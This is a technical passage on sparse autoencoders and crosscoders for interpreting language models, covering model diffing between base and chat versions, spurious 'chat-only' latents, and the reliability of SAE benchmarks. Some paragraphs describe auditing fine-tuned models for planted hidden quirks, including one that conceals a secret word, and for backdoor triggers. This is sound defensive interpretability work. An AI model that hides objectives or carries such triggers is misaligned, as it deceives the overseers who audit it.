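A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries exceeds a fixed value, so all the vectors that make it fire lie on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

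Under TopK, the order of the pre-activations determines which latents fire. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the activation vector leaves that order unchanged, so the selection depends on the vector's direction rather than its length. TopK therefore works best when concepts differ in direction. Its fixed k also suits concepts that all have about the same number of dimensions.

To test the first limitation, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. No flat boundary could isolate the clusters closer to the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 score for an inner one never exceeded 0.5. TopK latents had middling scores on both.

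The second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and similar total variance. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. This is worse than the ideal calculation for TopK, in which 32 latents keep 79% of a behaviour spread over 100 directions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them. An SAE with a sparsity penalty can therefore represent a behaviour with many dimensions if the penalty is low enough relative to the behaviour's strength, though each sample in this experiment contained only one concept.

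Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative called SpaDE, in which each latent has a reference point in activation space and the encoder measures the input's distance from each one. The sparsemax function converts these distances into activations that add up to 1, setting most of them to zero. The latents nearest the input are active, and their number can vary. A latent can therefore cover a small region around its reference point, including one that no flat boundary could isolate.

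SpaDE's best latents scored 1.0 on both the inner and the outer cluster. They also detected parts of speech perfectly in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the highest F1 score for each of the ten image classes, although latents in every design tended to fire on more than one class.

These results may not carry over to large language models. Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb, whereas a token in ordinary text can have dozens of active features. SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept across several overly specialised latents if the encoder is too sparse. A flat boundary is evidently good enough for concepts that a linear probe detects well, so ReLU and JumpReLU must miss those concepts for some other reason.

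## Comparing a base model with its chat version: false new concepts

The supposed reasoning latents were labeled too broadly, but they did respond to something in the model. When researchers compare two models to find out which concepts further training has added, an SAE's training objective can also produce evidence of a change that never happened. An L1 penalty can make a concept that both models represent appear to belong to only one.

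To build a chatbot, developers usually train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the initial training, so its effects may be easier to understand than the whole model. It can also introduce unwanted behaviour, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in how developers score answers. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for the search for changes that fine-tuning makes inside the model. A reliable list of the concepts it introduces would be valuable for safety, because behavioural tests cover only the problems someone thought to test for.

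### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a kind of SAE that can be trained on two models at once. For each token, it takes the activation vectors from the same layer of both models, and its encoder combines them into a single set of latent activations z. Each model then has its own decoder. Leaving out the offsets, the two reconstructions are

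x̂(base) = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + z₃b₃ + …

x̂(chat) = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + z₃c₃ + …

A latent therefore has one activation but two directions, b for the base model and c for the chat model. These directions can have any length, and their lengths are what analysts compare. If b has a length of zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and the natural reading is that its concept exists only in the chat model. The usual score, with |b| and |c| as the lengths, is

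score = ½ × [1 + (|c| − |b|) / (the larger of |c| and |b|)]

The score is 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if b is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9 and "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

The original crosscoder adds the two models' reconstruction errors to an L1 penalty:

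penalty = λ × [z₁(|b₁| + |c₁|) + z₂(|b₂| + |c₂|) + …]

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also has.

### How the weaker copy disappears

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and let λ be 1. The latent's contribution to each model carries its own charge, so the shrinkage formula for an ordinary SAE, max(a − λ/2, 0), applies to each model separately:

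chat model: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

base model: 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, so the contribution is 0

The base decoder shrinks to zero, an effect Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, and the latent gets a score of 1. An analyst would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept, when it had only made an existing one two and a half times as strong. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

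The problem depends on how the penalty combines the two lengths. An ordinary L1 SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would penalize the length of the joined decoder column, √(|b|² + |c|²), instead of |b| + |c|. In the example, this would shrink both contributions by the same proportion, to about 0.54 and 0.21. The score would be 0.8, the same as for the true strengths, so the latent would not count as chat-only.

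### How one concept becomes two latents

A concept can also look new when it is equally strong in both models. If a shared latent fires at strength 1 and its two decoder directions each have length 1, its penalty is λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with only the chat direction and one with only the base direction. If both fire at strength 1, they give the same reconstruction and their total penalty is also λ + λ = 2λ. The L1 objective therefore has the same value for the correct shared latent as for the two separate ones, which falsely indicate that fine-tuning added one concept and removed another. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

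Splitting the concept can even use one fewer latent. Suppose the two models use the same concept in overlapping but different contexts. An accurate dictionary would need three latents: one for contexts where both models use the concept, one for contexts where only the base model does, and one for contexts where only the chat model does. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss.

In their L1 crosscoder, the researchers found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Fine-tuning had apparently changed when the model used those concepts, which is a real difference, but the concepts weren't new.

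BatchTopK removes both incentives. It has no penalty on decoder length, so in the shrinkage example the base direction keeps its correct relative length. It also limits the number of active latents, and splitting a shared concept would use two of them instead of one on every token where both models use the concept.

### The latent-scaling test

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues multiply a latent's chat direction by its activation on each token, then find the single factor β that makes the result fit a set of target vectors best. With d for the chat direction and y for the target,

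β = the value that minimises the sum over tokens of ‖βzd − y‖²

They compute β for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the concept is largely absent from the base model when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

Detecting each failure requires a different target. For shrinkage, the target is what remains of each model's activations after subtracting every other latent's contribution. In the numerical example, this leaves 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.4. For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. If other latents reconstruct the concept at full strength on 60% of the tokens where the chat-only latent fires, the ratio is about 0.6. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio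 is below 0.5, so they would reject the latents in both examples.

### How many latents failed

The main experiment compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, an L0 of about 100, and the same training mixture of web text and conversations. The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models.

| Fine-tuned model | Chat-only latents, L1 | False | Chat-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
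|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen-1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

With an L1 penalty, 2,132 latents were wrongly identified as new to Gemma's chat version, compared with one under BatchTopK. Width, training text and L0 were matched, so the sparsity rule probably caused the difference. The earlier SAE cases were mostly about concepts that the objective hid or distorted, but here most of the supposedly new concepts found with L1 were already in the base model.

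The table probably understates the problem under L1, because a latent counts as false only if one of its ratios exceeds 0.6. Shrinkage ratios in Gemma's L1 crosscoder reached only about 0.5, so this count would miss latents affected by shrinkage alone, including the one in the example. When both ratios had to be below 0.2, the L1 crosscoder had 13 chat-specific latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301.

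That last figure is also more than twice the 134 latents that BatchTopK's decoder lengths identified as chat-only. The length score under BatchTopK produces few false positives but misses latents that pass a strict version of the scaling test. For the medical model it identified no latents, although 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

### The chat concepts that survived

Several of BatchTopK's surviving latents concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on stereotypes, with an activation of 47.9 on an insulting remark about French people and zero on a question about building a bomb. A third fires after the model has already refused.

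Other latents detect false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text. One responds to personal questions, especially about the model itself. Its activation was 57.1 when a user asked Gemma about a time it had been scared, but only 15.7 when the question was about people in general.

Strengthening the two refusal latents changed the Gemma chat model's answer to "How do I make cheese?" in ways that matched their labels. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model declined, citing complexity and safety. With the stereotype latent, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases it then discussed making cheese.

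Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the difference in behaviour between the two models. They took the base model's activations, added the chat-decoder contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

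Using all their latents, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The researchers then took the 3,176 latents with the highest length scores in each crosscoder and split them in half by score. Under BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the lower-scoring half by only 6%. Under L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the higher-scoring half under BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the relevant differences, but decoder lengths did not show which latents captured them.

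This test gives little evidence about the 134 chat-only latents, since they make up less than a tenth of BatchTopK's higher-scoring half. Much of the effect also comes from the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Copying the chat model's activations on those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they reconstructed.

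Even a latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that the chat model has begun to use in other situations.

### Small changes that BatchTopK misses

A crosscoder favours shared concepts because a latent for a shared concept reduces the error in both models. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, which is more than the 1.0 from a latent that helps only the chat model. When they gave each model its own limit on active latents, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones didn't rise.

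The disadvantage is much greater for a small change. Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept of strength 0.5 on one token in a thousand. By the earlier formula, p × a², representing it reduces the reconstruction error by 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025. Representing a shared concept that is equally frequent and has a strength of 2 in both models reduces the error by 0.001 × (4 + 4) = 0.008, or 32 times as much. Using a latent for a rare, specific change therefore reduces a crosscoder's error very little. This may help explain why latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

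*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested this on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models. The BatchTopK crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The paper's alternative design reserves some latents for each model and fixes their decoder directions for the other model at zero. It learned exclusive concepts sooner and recovered more of them, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. But it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive or produced more latents that matched no concept.

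They then compared models from different developers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the new design found a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and several narrower ones, such as one about Taiwan. A standard crosscoder found only one, less exclusive version of the broad latent. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the new design found a latent that controls refusals over copyright, a difference the researchers had not expected. However, most latents in the reserved groups did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening and argue that false alarms do less harm than misses in a safety audit. They also report that it can perform poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

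*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten fine-tuned models with the models they were made from. Other researchers had fine-tuned each of the ten to have a specific hidden quirk. Some had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, and one showed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. Others had been trained on bad advice in one field, such as finance, and behaved badly in general as a result.

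The Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only latents outside a reserved shared group can reduce this error. A concept that is equally strong in both models cancels out of the difference, so it no longer competes with the small change. Training also includes text written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are more common.

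| Crosscoder | Models whose quirk it identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| BatchTopK with some latents designated as shared | 6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 |

A method succeeded if the researchers found a latent whose strongest examples matched the quirk, and if strengthening or weakening that latent changed the model's behaviour to match. Kassem and colleagues attribute BatchTopK's misses to shared concepts using up the limited number of latents that can be active. But doubling that limit, k, did not help, which suggests that the misses are due more to the quirks contributing little to the reconstruction error than to the sparsity limit. The Delta-Crosscoder changes the loss, the allocation of latents and the training text together, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made it succeed.

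A method designed to find small differences might also report false ones. To test this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0.5 means equal decoder lengths, every latent outside the shared group stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour in a way that suggested a real difference. This rules out false reports when nothing has changed, but not when training has changed the model in one respect and the crosscoder also attributes older concepts to that training. In several cases, strengthening a latent found by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original also produced the fine-tuned model's quirk in the original. For example, the original model rejected a false claim about baking but endorsed it when the corresponding latent was strengthened. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model use a direction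 it could already respond to.

We can also train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activation vectors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this method with an L1 crosscoder in a search for hidden triggers planted by fine-tuning. In the shrinkage example, the SAE would receive a signal of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It would not need latents for concepts that stayed the same, but we could not tell from the difference alone whether the concept was new or had grown stronger.

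## Probing 113 datasets, and what the standard benchmarks can detect

Studies designed to find absorption, unstable latents or false new concepts have found them, but they don't show how well an SAE's latents track concepts in general. To measure this, researchers take texts labelled for a concept, train one classifier, called a probe, on the model's full activation vector and another on a few SAE latents, and compare the two on new texts.

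If the classifier trained on activations succeeds and the one trained on latents fails, the language model represents the concept but no small group of latents does. The SAE may have left the concept in the reconstruction error or scattered it over many latents. Increasing k, the number of latents the classifier uses, helps distinguish these cases because it makes only a scattered concept easier to detect. In either case, an analyst reading the labels of the most active latents would probably miss the concept.

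### What SAE probes add to ordinary ones

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) makes this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". It uses Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeats the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with a TopK SAE from Llama Scope. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

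For each task, they ranked the latents by

|average activation on positive texts − average activation on negative texts|

and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. All activations came from the last token of the text. This ranking favours latents that fire strongly. A latent that fires at 10 on 5% of the positive texts scores 0.5, while a latent that fires at 0.4 on every positive text and never on a negative one scores 0.4, although only the second separates the classes perfectly. Some of the failures of small SAE probes could therefore come from the choice of latents.

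Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five methods that use the activations directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at its test score. This avoids overstating the SAE probes' performance by picking the best of many on test scores. They ran the procedure with the five methods alone, then again with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures how much the SAE probes contribute.

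With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. An extra method can lower the average because it sometimes scores best on validation data by luck. The researchers also tried four settings where data were scarce or flawed. They expected SAEs to be more useful there, since a probe has little left to learn when a latent already matches the concept.

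| Setting | What changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts translated, reworded or made harder (8 tasks) | Often worse than logistic regression |

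Validation scores are unreliable when labels are flipped or test texts are shifted, so in those two settings the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes also gave no average gain on Llama in the first three settings.

The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent identified the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. The dictionary may contain another latent for the French phrase, but selecting latents on English examples would not favor it. An analyst who labelled the English latent "living rooms" would expect it to work in both languages.

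Reading only the last token could put SAEs at a disadvantage, because a latent may fire earlier in the text. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers therefore also took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. SAE probes then beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But that baseline still used only one token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks.

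These results cover concepts for which someone already has labelled examples, so they don't settle how useful SAEs are for finding unexpected ones. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality, one latent repeatedly fired on plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as correct. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. However, logistic regression had also flagged some of the bad labels, so discovering the problem did not require an SAE.

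In some tasks, the labels of latents were less reliable than the latents themselves. One latent separated Italian places from others almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatically written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search of the labels for Italy would have missed it.

### Why L0 mattered more than width

Before running the main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. Width made almost no difference, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better. On almost all the tasks, probes also improved as k grew, usually gradually rather than in one jump. This gradual improvement suggests that the SAEs had spread many of these concepts over several latents instead of losing them.

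The effect of L0 fits the earlier evidence that a tight limit excludes weak features and mixes others together, but the number of active latents could also explain it. If only 20 latents are active on the last token, most of the 16 chosen for a probe will usually be zero, so the probe gets little information. At an L0 of several hundred, more of the chosen latents carry some signal, even if each is less specific. Better probes at high L0 therefore don't prove that individual latents match concepts better.

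If the missing concepts were mainly rare ones, wider SAEs should have performed better, because wider dictionaries covered rarer concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet and the SAEs here ranged up to a million latents. Most of the 113 concepts are probably common enough that a dictionary of 16,000 latents represents them about as well as a much wider one. It's also possible that wider dictionaries gained useful latents, but that absorption and finer splitting cancelled the benefit for probes restricted to a few latents.

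### Rare in the probe's data

The class-imbalance experiment varies only the share of positive examples in the probe's data. The SAE had already been trained on general text, so its dictionary was the same whether 5% or 50% of the probe's examples were positive. The experiment shows that existing latents don't, on average, make it easier to learn a concept from a small share of positive examples, but it doesn't test whether the SAE has latents for concepts that were rare in its own training text.

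A concept's frequency can differ greatly between the two datasets. In the balanced "living room" task, half the texts contain the phrase, far more than in ordinary writing. Even in the most unbalanced setting, one example in 20 is positive, a much higher rate than that of any concept at the edge of coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet.

A direct test would keep the probe's data balanced and sort the tasks by how often each concept occurs in the SAE's training text. If the reconstruction term and limited width cause the losses, the gap between ordinary and SAE probes should be largest for the rarest concepts and narrow in wider dictionaries. If the sparsity rule causes them, the gap should depend on how strongly the concept is represented in the activations, and narrow as L0 rises. Kantamneni and colleagues report neither breakdown.

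### How the designs compare on SAEBench

Gemma Scope contains only JumpReLU SAEs, so its results can't show how the training objective affects probing. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M in seven designs: L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing, a variant that changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 between 20 and 1,000. Because all SAEs for a given model processed the same 500 million tokens in the same order, differences between designs at the same width and L0 come from the objective and the training method.

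SAEBench scores each SAE on eight metrics. The probing metric uses 35 tasks from five datasets and concentrates on classifiers with a single latent. The absorption metric extends the first-letter test to partial absorption. For each word, it measures how much the letter's main latents (M) and all other latents (A) contribute to the first-letter direction, and computes

absorption = A / (A + M)

If the main latent contributes 1 and a latent for the particular word contributes 3, the score is 0.75. With the published settings, A includes every other active latent with a positive contribution, however small, so part of the score may reflect chance overlaps between directions.

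At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and L1. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, except that P-annealing and L1 still did worse. The ranking on absorption was quite different. Matryoshka had the least absorption and L1 the most, and P-annealing consistently beat Gated, although its reconstruction was worse. Absorption also increased with width in every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka.

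Matryoshka SAEs led on probing in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, but the best single-latent scores came from L1 SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The L1 objective is biased against weak features, yet with a low enough penalty its best latents were at least as good as any other design's for these concepts. The size of the penalty may matter more here than its form. Karvonen and colleagues caution that probing scores varied little across designs, widths and levels of sparsity.

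Kantamneni and colleagues ran their own tasks on SAEs from this suite, using eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Which metrics track known quality

A benchmark can reveal a better design only if it is precise enough to detect the difference and measures something related to quality. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of SAEBench's metrics against these conditions. The audit excluded the absorption metric because that metric diagnoses one fault rather than overall quality.

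Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, all the variation was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs.

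Chanin tested whether the metrics measure quality by adapting three of them to SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where the true features are known. He then scored 35 SAEs of five designs. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each metric and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features. For probing and TPP, the correlation includes only features common enough that the SAE should have a latent for them.

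| Metric | Score of the SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with known quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, SAEBench's tasks, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Probing, the 113 tasks, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
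| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

RAVEL tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. In automated interpretability, one language model labels each latent and another uses the label to predict which texts activate it. Neither test makes sense on artificial data without language.

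Spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores an SAE by how much switching off its latents corrects a biased classifier, as in the Bias in Bios experiment. When the test switched off 50 latents or more, better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect. With 10 latents, the smallest difference TPP can reliably detect is larger than the score itself.

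Chanin also tracked the metrics while four SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that the SAEs were getting worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric. These results weaken some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, whose advantage at removing gender from a classifier of professions came from this kind of test. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have lower absorption does not depend on either metric.

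Probing on the 113 tasks was the most reliable metric apart from reconstruction, mainly because it averages over many datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully. It separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs well. But when Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, most metrics varied more between training runs than between variants. For nine of the 34 scores, including SAEBench's single-latent probing, a different variant scored best under each of the three training seeds. A paper that trains each design once and reports a small gain on such a score has not shown that the change in objective caused it.

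Probing also does little to distinguish between SAEs when accuracy is near its maximum. On the artificial data, classifiers with 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A combination of imperfect latents is often enough to classify a concept, and the classifier can set a threshold that ignores a latent's false activations, whereas an analyst reading the same latents one by one can't correct for their errors in this way.

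A probe can also succeed on a concept for which the SAE has no latent. As a control, Chanin included features too rare for the dictionary and expected their scores to be unrelated to the SAE's quality. This was true in the standard version of the data, but in two other versions, where features were more frequent or varied more in strength, scores on the supposedly missing features rose with SAE quality, with correlations of about 0.7. Chanin attributes this to latents for related features, which gave the probe an indirect signal. A good probing score for "harmful request" could likewise come from latents for weapons, drugs and angry language, even if the SAE has no latent for harm itself.

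### Scores from random directions

A benchmark's noise and its correlation with quality matter less if an SAE can score well on it without learning. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether one can by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training only the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, the best random variant for each metric scored close to a fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for single-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL.

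No single variant achieved all these scores. The table gives the averages of three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| What was random | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
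| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The variant with the fixed random decoder has the best probing score of the three, but probing never uses the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder columns of a trained SAE so that every latent had the wrong direction. The probing and interpretability scores stayed the same within noise, because both depend only on when latents fire. An SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn when to fire, and it can score well on both metrics.

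A fixed random encoder is a fairer control for probing. It scored 0.08 below the fully trained SAE when probes used one latent and 0.12 below when they used five, and both gaps are well above Chanin's smallest reliable differences. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. These metrics can therefore distinguish learned latents from random ones, although the closest comparisons suggest otherwise.

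In the variant whose decoder stayed near its random start, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the column could still gain a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, including that of a real feature. The variant's high score for editing facts shows that an SAE can do well on this metric without accurate directions, but it doesn't show that the SAE learned nothing.

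The match also looks less close under statistical tests. Across 30 comparisons covering two designs and three model layers, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

The random scores are still high enough to change how we interpret a benchmark. In a reduced version of SAEBench, Chanin compared a trained SAE with a random encoder that had about the same L0. With five latents per task, the trained SAE scored 0.858 and the random encoder scored 0.744. If guessing scores 0.5, the random encoder achieved about two-thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. It can do this because, among thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

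Interpretability scores have a similar floor. For each latent, SAEBench's test shows the judge ten random texts and four that activate the latent. If the latent rarely fires, a judge that always predicted "inactive" would be right on 10 of 14 texts, or 0.71. Chanin's random encoder scored 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which lowers the floor to 0.5, so their scores can't be compared directly with these. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized language model were only slightly less interpretable than SAEs trained on the fully trained model.

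### What an average leaves out

All the interpretability scores above are averages over latents in the dictionary. SAEBench draws 1,000 non-dead latents at random and scores each one. A concept without a latent can't be sampled, so the number of concepts the dictionary missed doesn't affect the score.

The average score can fall when a dictionary becomes more complete. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents for common concepts, each with a score of 0.9. Another SAE has the same latents plus 500 for rare concepts, which are harder to label and score 0.7 each. The second SAE's average is 0.83, so it looks worse even though it covers more concepts.

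The test also tends to exclude very rare latents, so a good average describes only the latents common enough to be scored. SAEBench collects examples from 2 million tokens of text. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire about twice in that sample, too few times to write a label and then test it on other examples. Latents near the limit of coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet, at about one token in 12 million, would usually not fire at all.

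Probing starts from a list of concepts, so it can in principle detect a missing one. But the list contains only concepts that someone has labelled, and averaging hides individual losses. If an SAE loses one of the 113 concepts completely and accuracy on that task falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average falls by 0.4/113, or 0.0035. This metric is unusually precise, but that drop is still below its smallest reliable difference of 0.004. Reporting each concept's accuracy beside that of an ordinary probe would show the loss.

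In SAEBench, wider dictionaries had better interpretability and reconstruction scores in all designs, but absorption got worse. Someone choosing a dictionary by average interpretability would pick the widest and not see that its general latents were less reliable.

### Weighting latents by frequency

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025 that an average over latents gives too little weight to the ones analysts meet most often. Some SAEs have a small group of latents that fire on a large share of tokens and are hard to interpret. They hardly affect an average in which every latent counts equally, but they make up a good part of the explanation for any particular token. The proposed remedy is to weight each latent's interpretability score s by its frequency f:

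weighted score = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The frequencies sum to L0, the average number of active latents. The weighted score therefore describes a latent drawn at random from those active in ordinary text, whereas the usual score describes one drawn from the whole dictionary.

An SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 might have 50 latents that each fire on half of all tokens, and 10,000 latents that each fire on one token in a million.

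| Group | Share of the ordinary score | Share of the weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 very common latents | 0.08% | 25% |
| 10,000 very rare latents | 15% | 0.01% |

If the common latents mean nothing, the ordinary score barely changes, even though a quarter of what an analyst reads on an average token is useless. The weighted score is clearly better for understanding typical text.

The weighting has the opposite effect on rare latents. If the scores of all 10,000 rare latents fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the ordinary score would drop by 0.06 and the weighted score by 0.00004. A developer who tuned an SAE on the weighted score would have almost no reason to make its rare latents interpretable. The reconstruction error already gives rare features little weight, and using the weighted score to choose between trained SAEs would repeat that bias.

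The right weighting depends on how serious a mistake would be, and frequency is a poor guide to that when the concept is a rare but dangerous request. Reporting interpretability separately for each range of frequencies would show both kinds of problem. It would still cover only existing latents, so it would have to accompany a coverage test like the one on Claude 3 Sonnet.

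## Harmful intent and hidden objectives: safety-relevant concepts in practice

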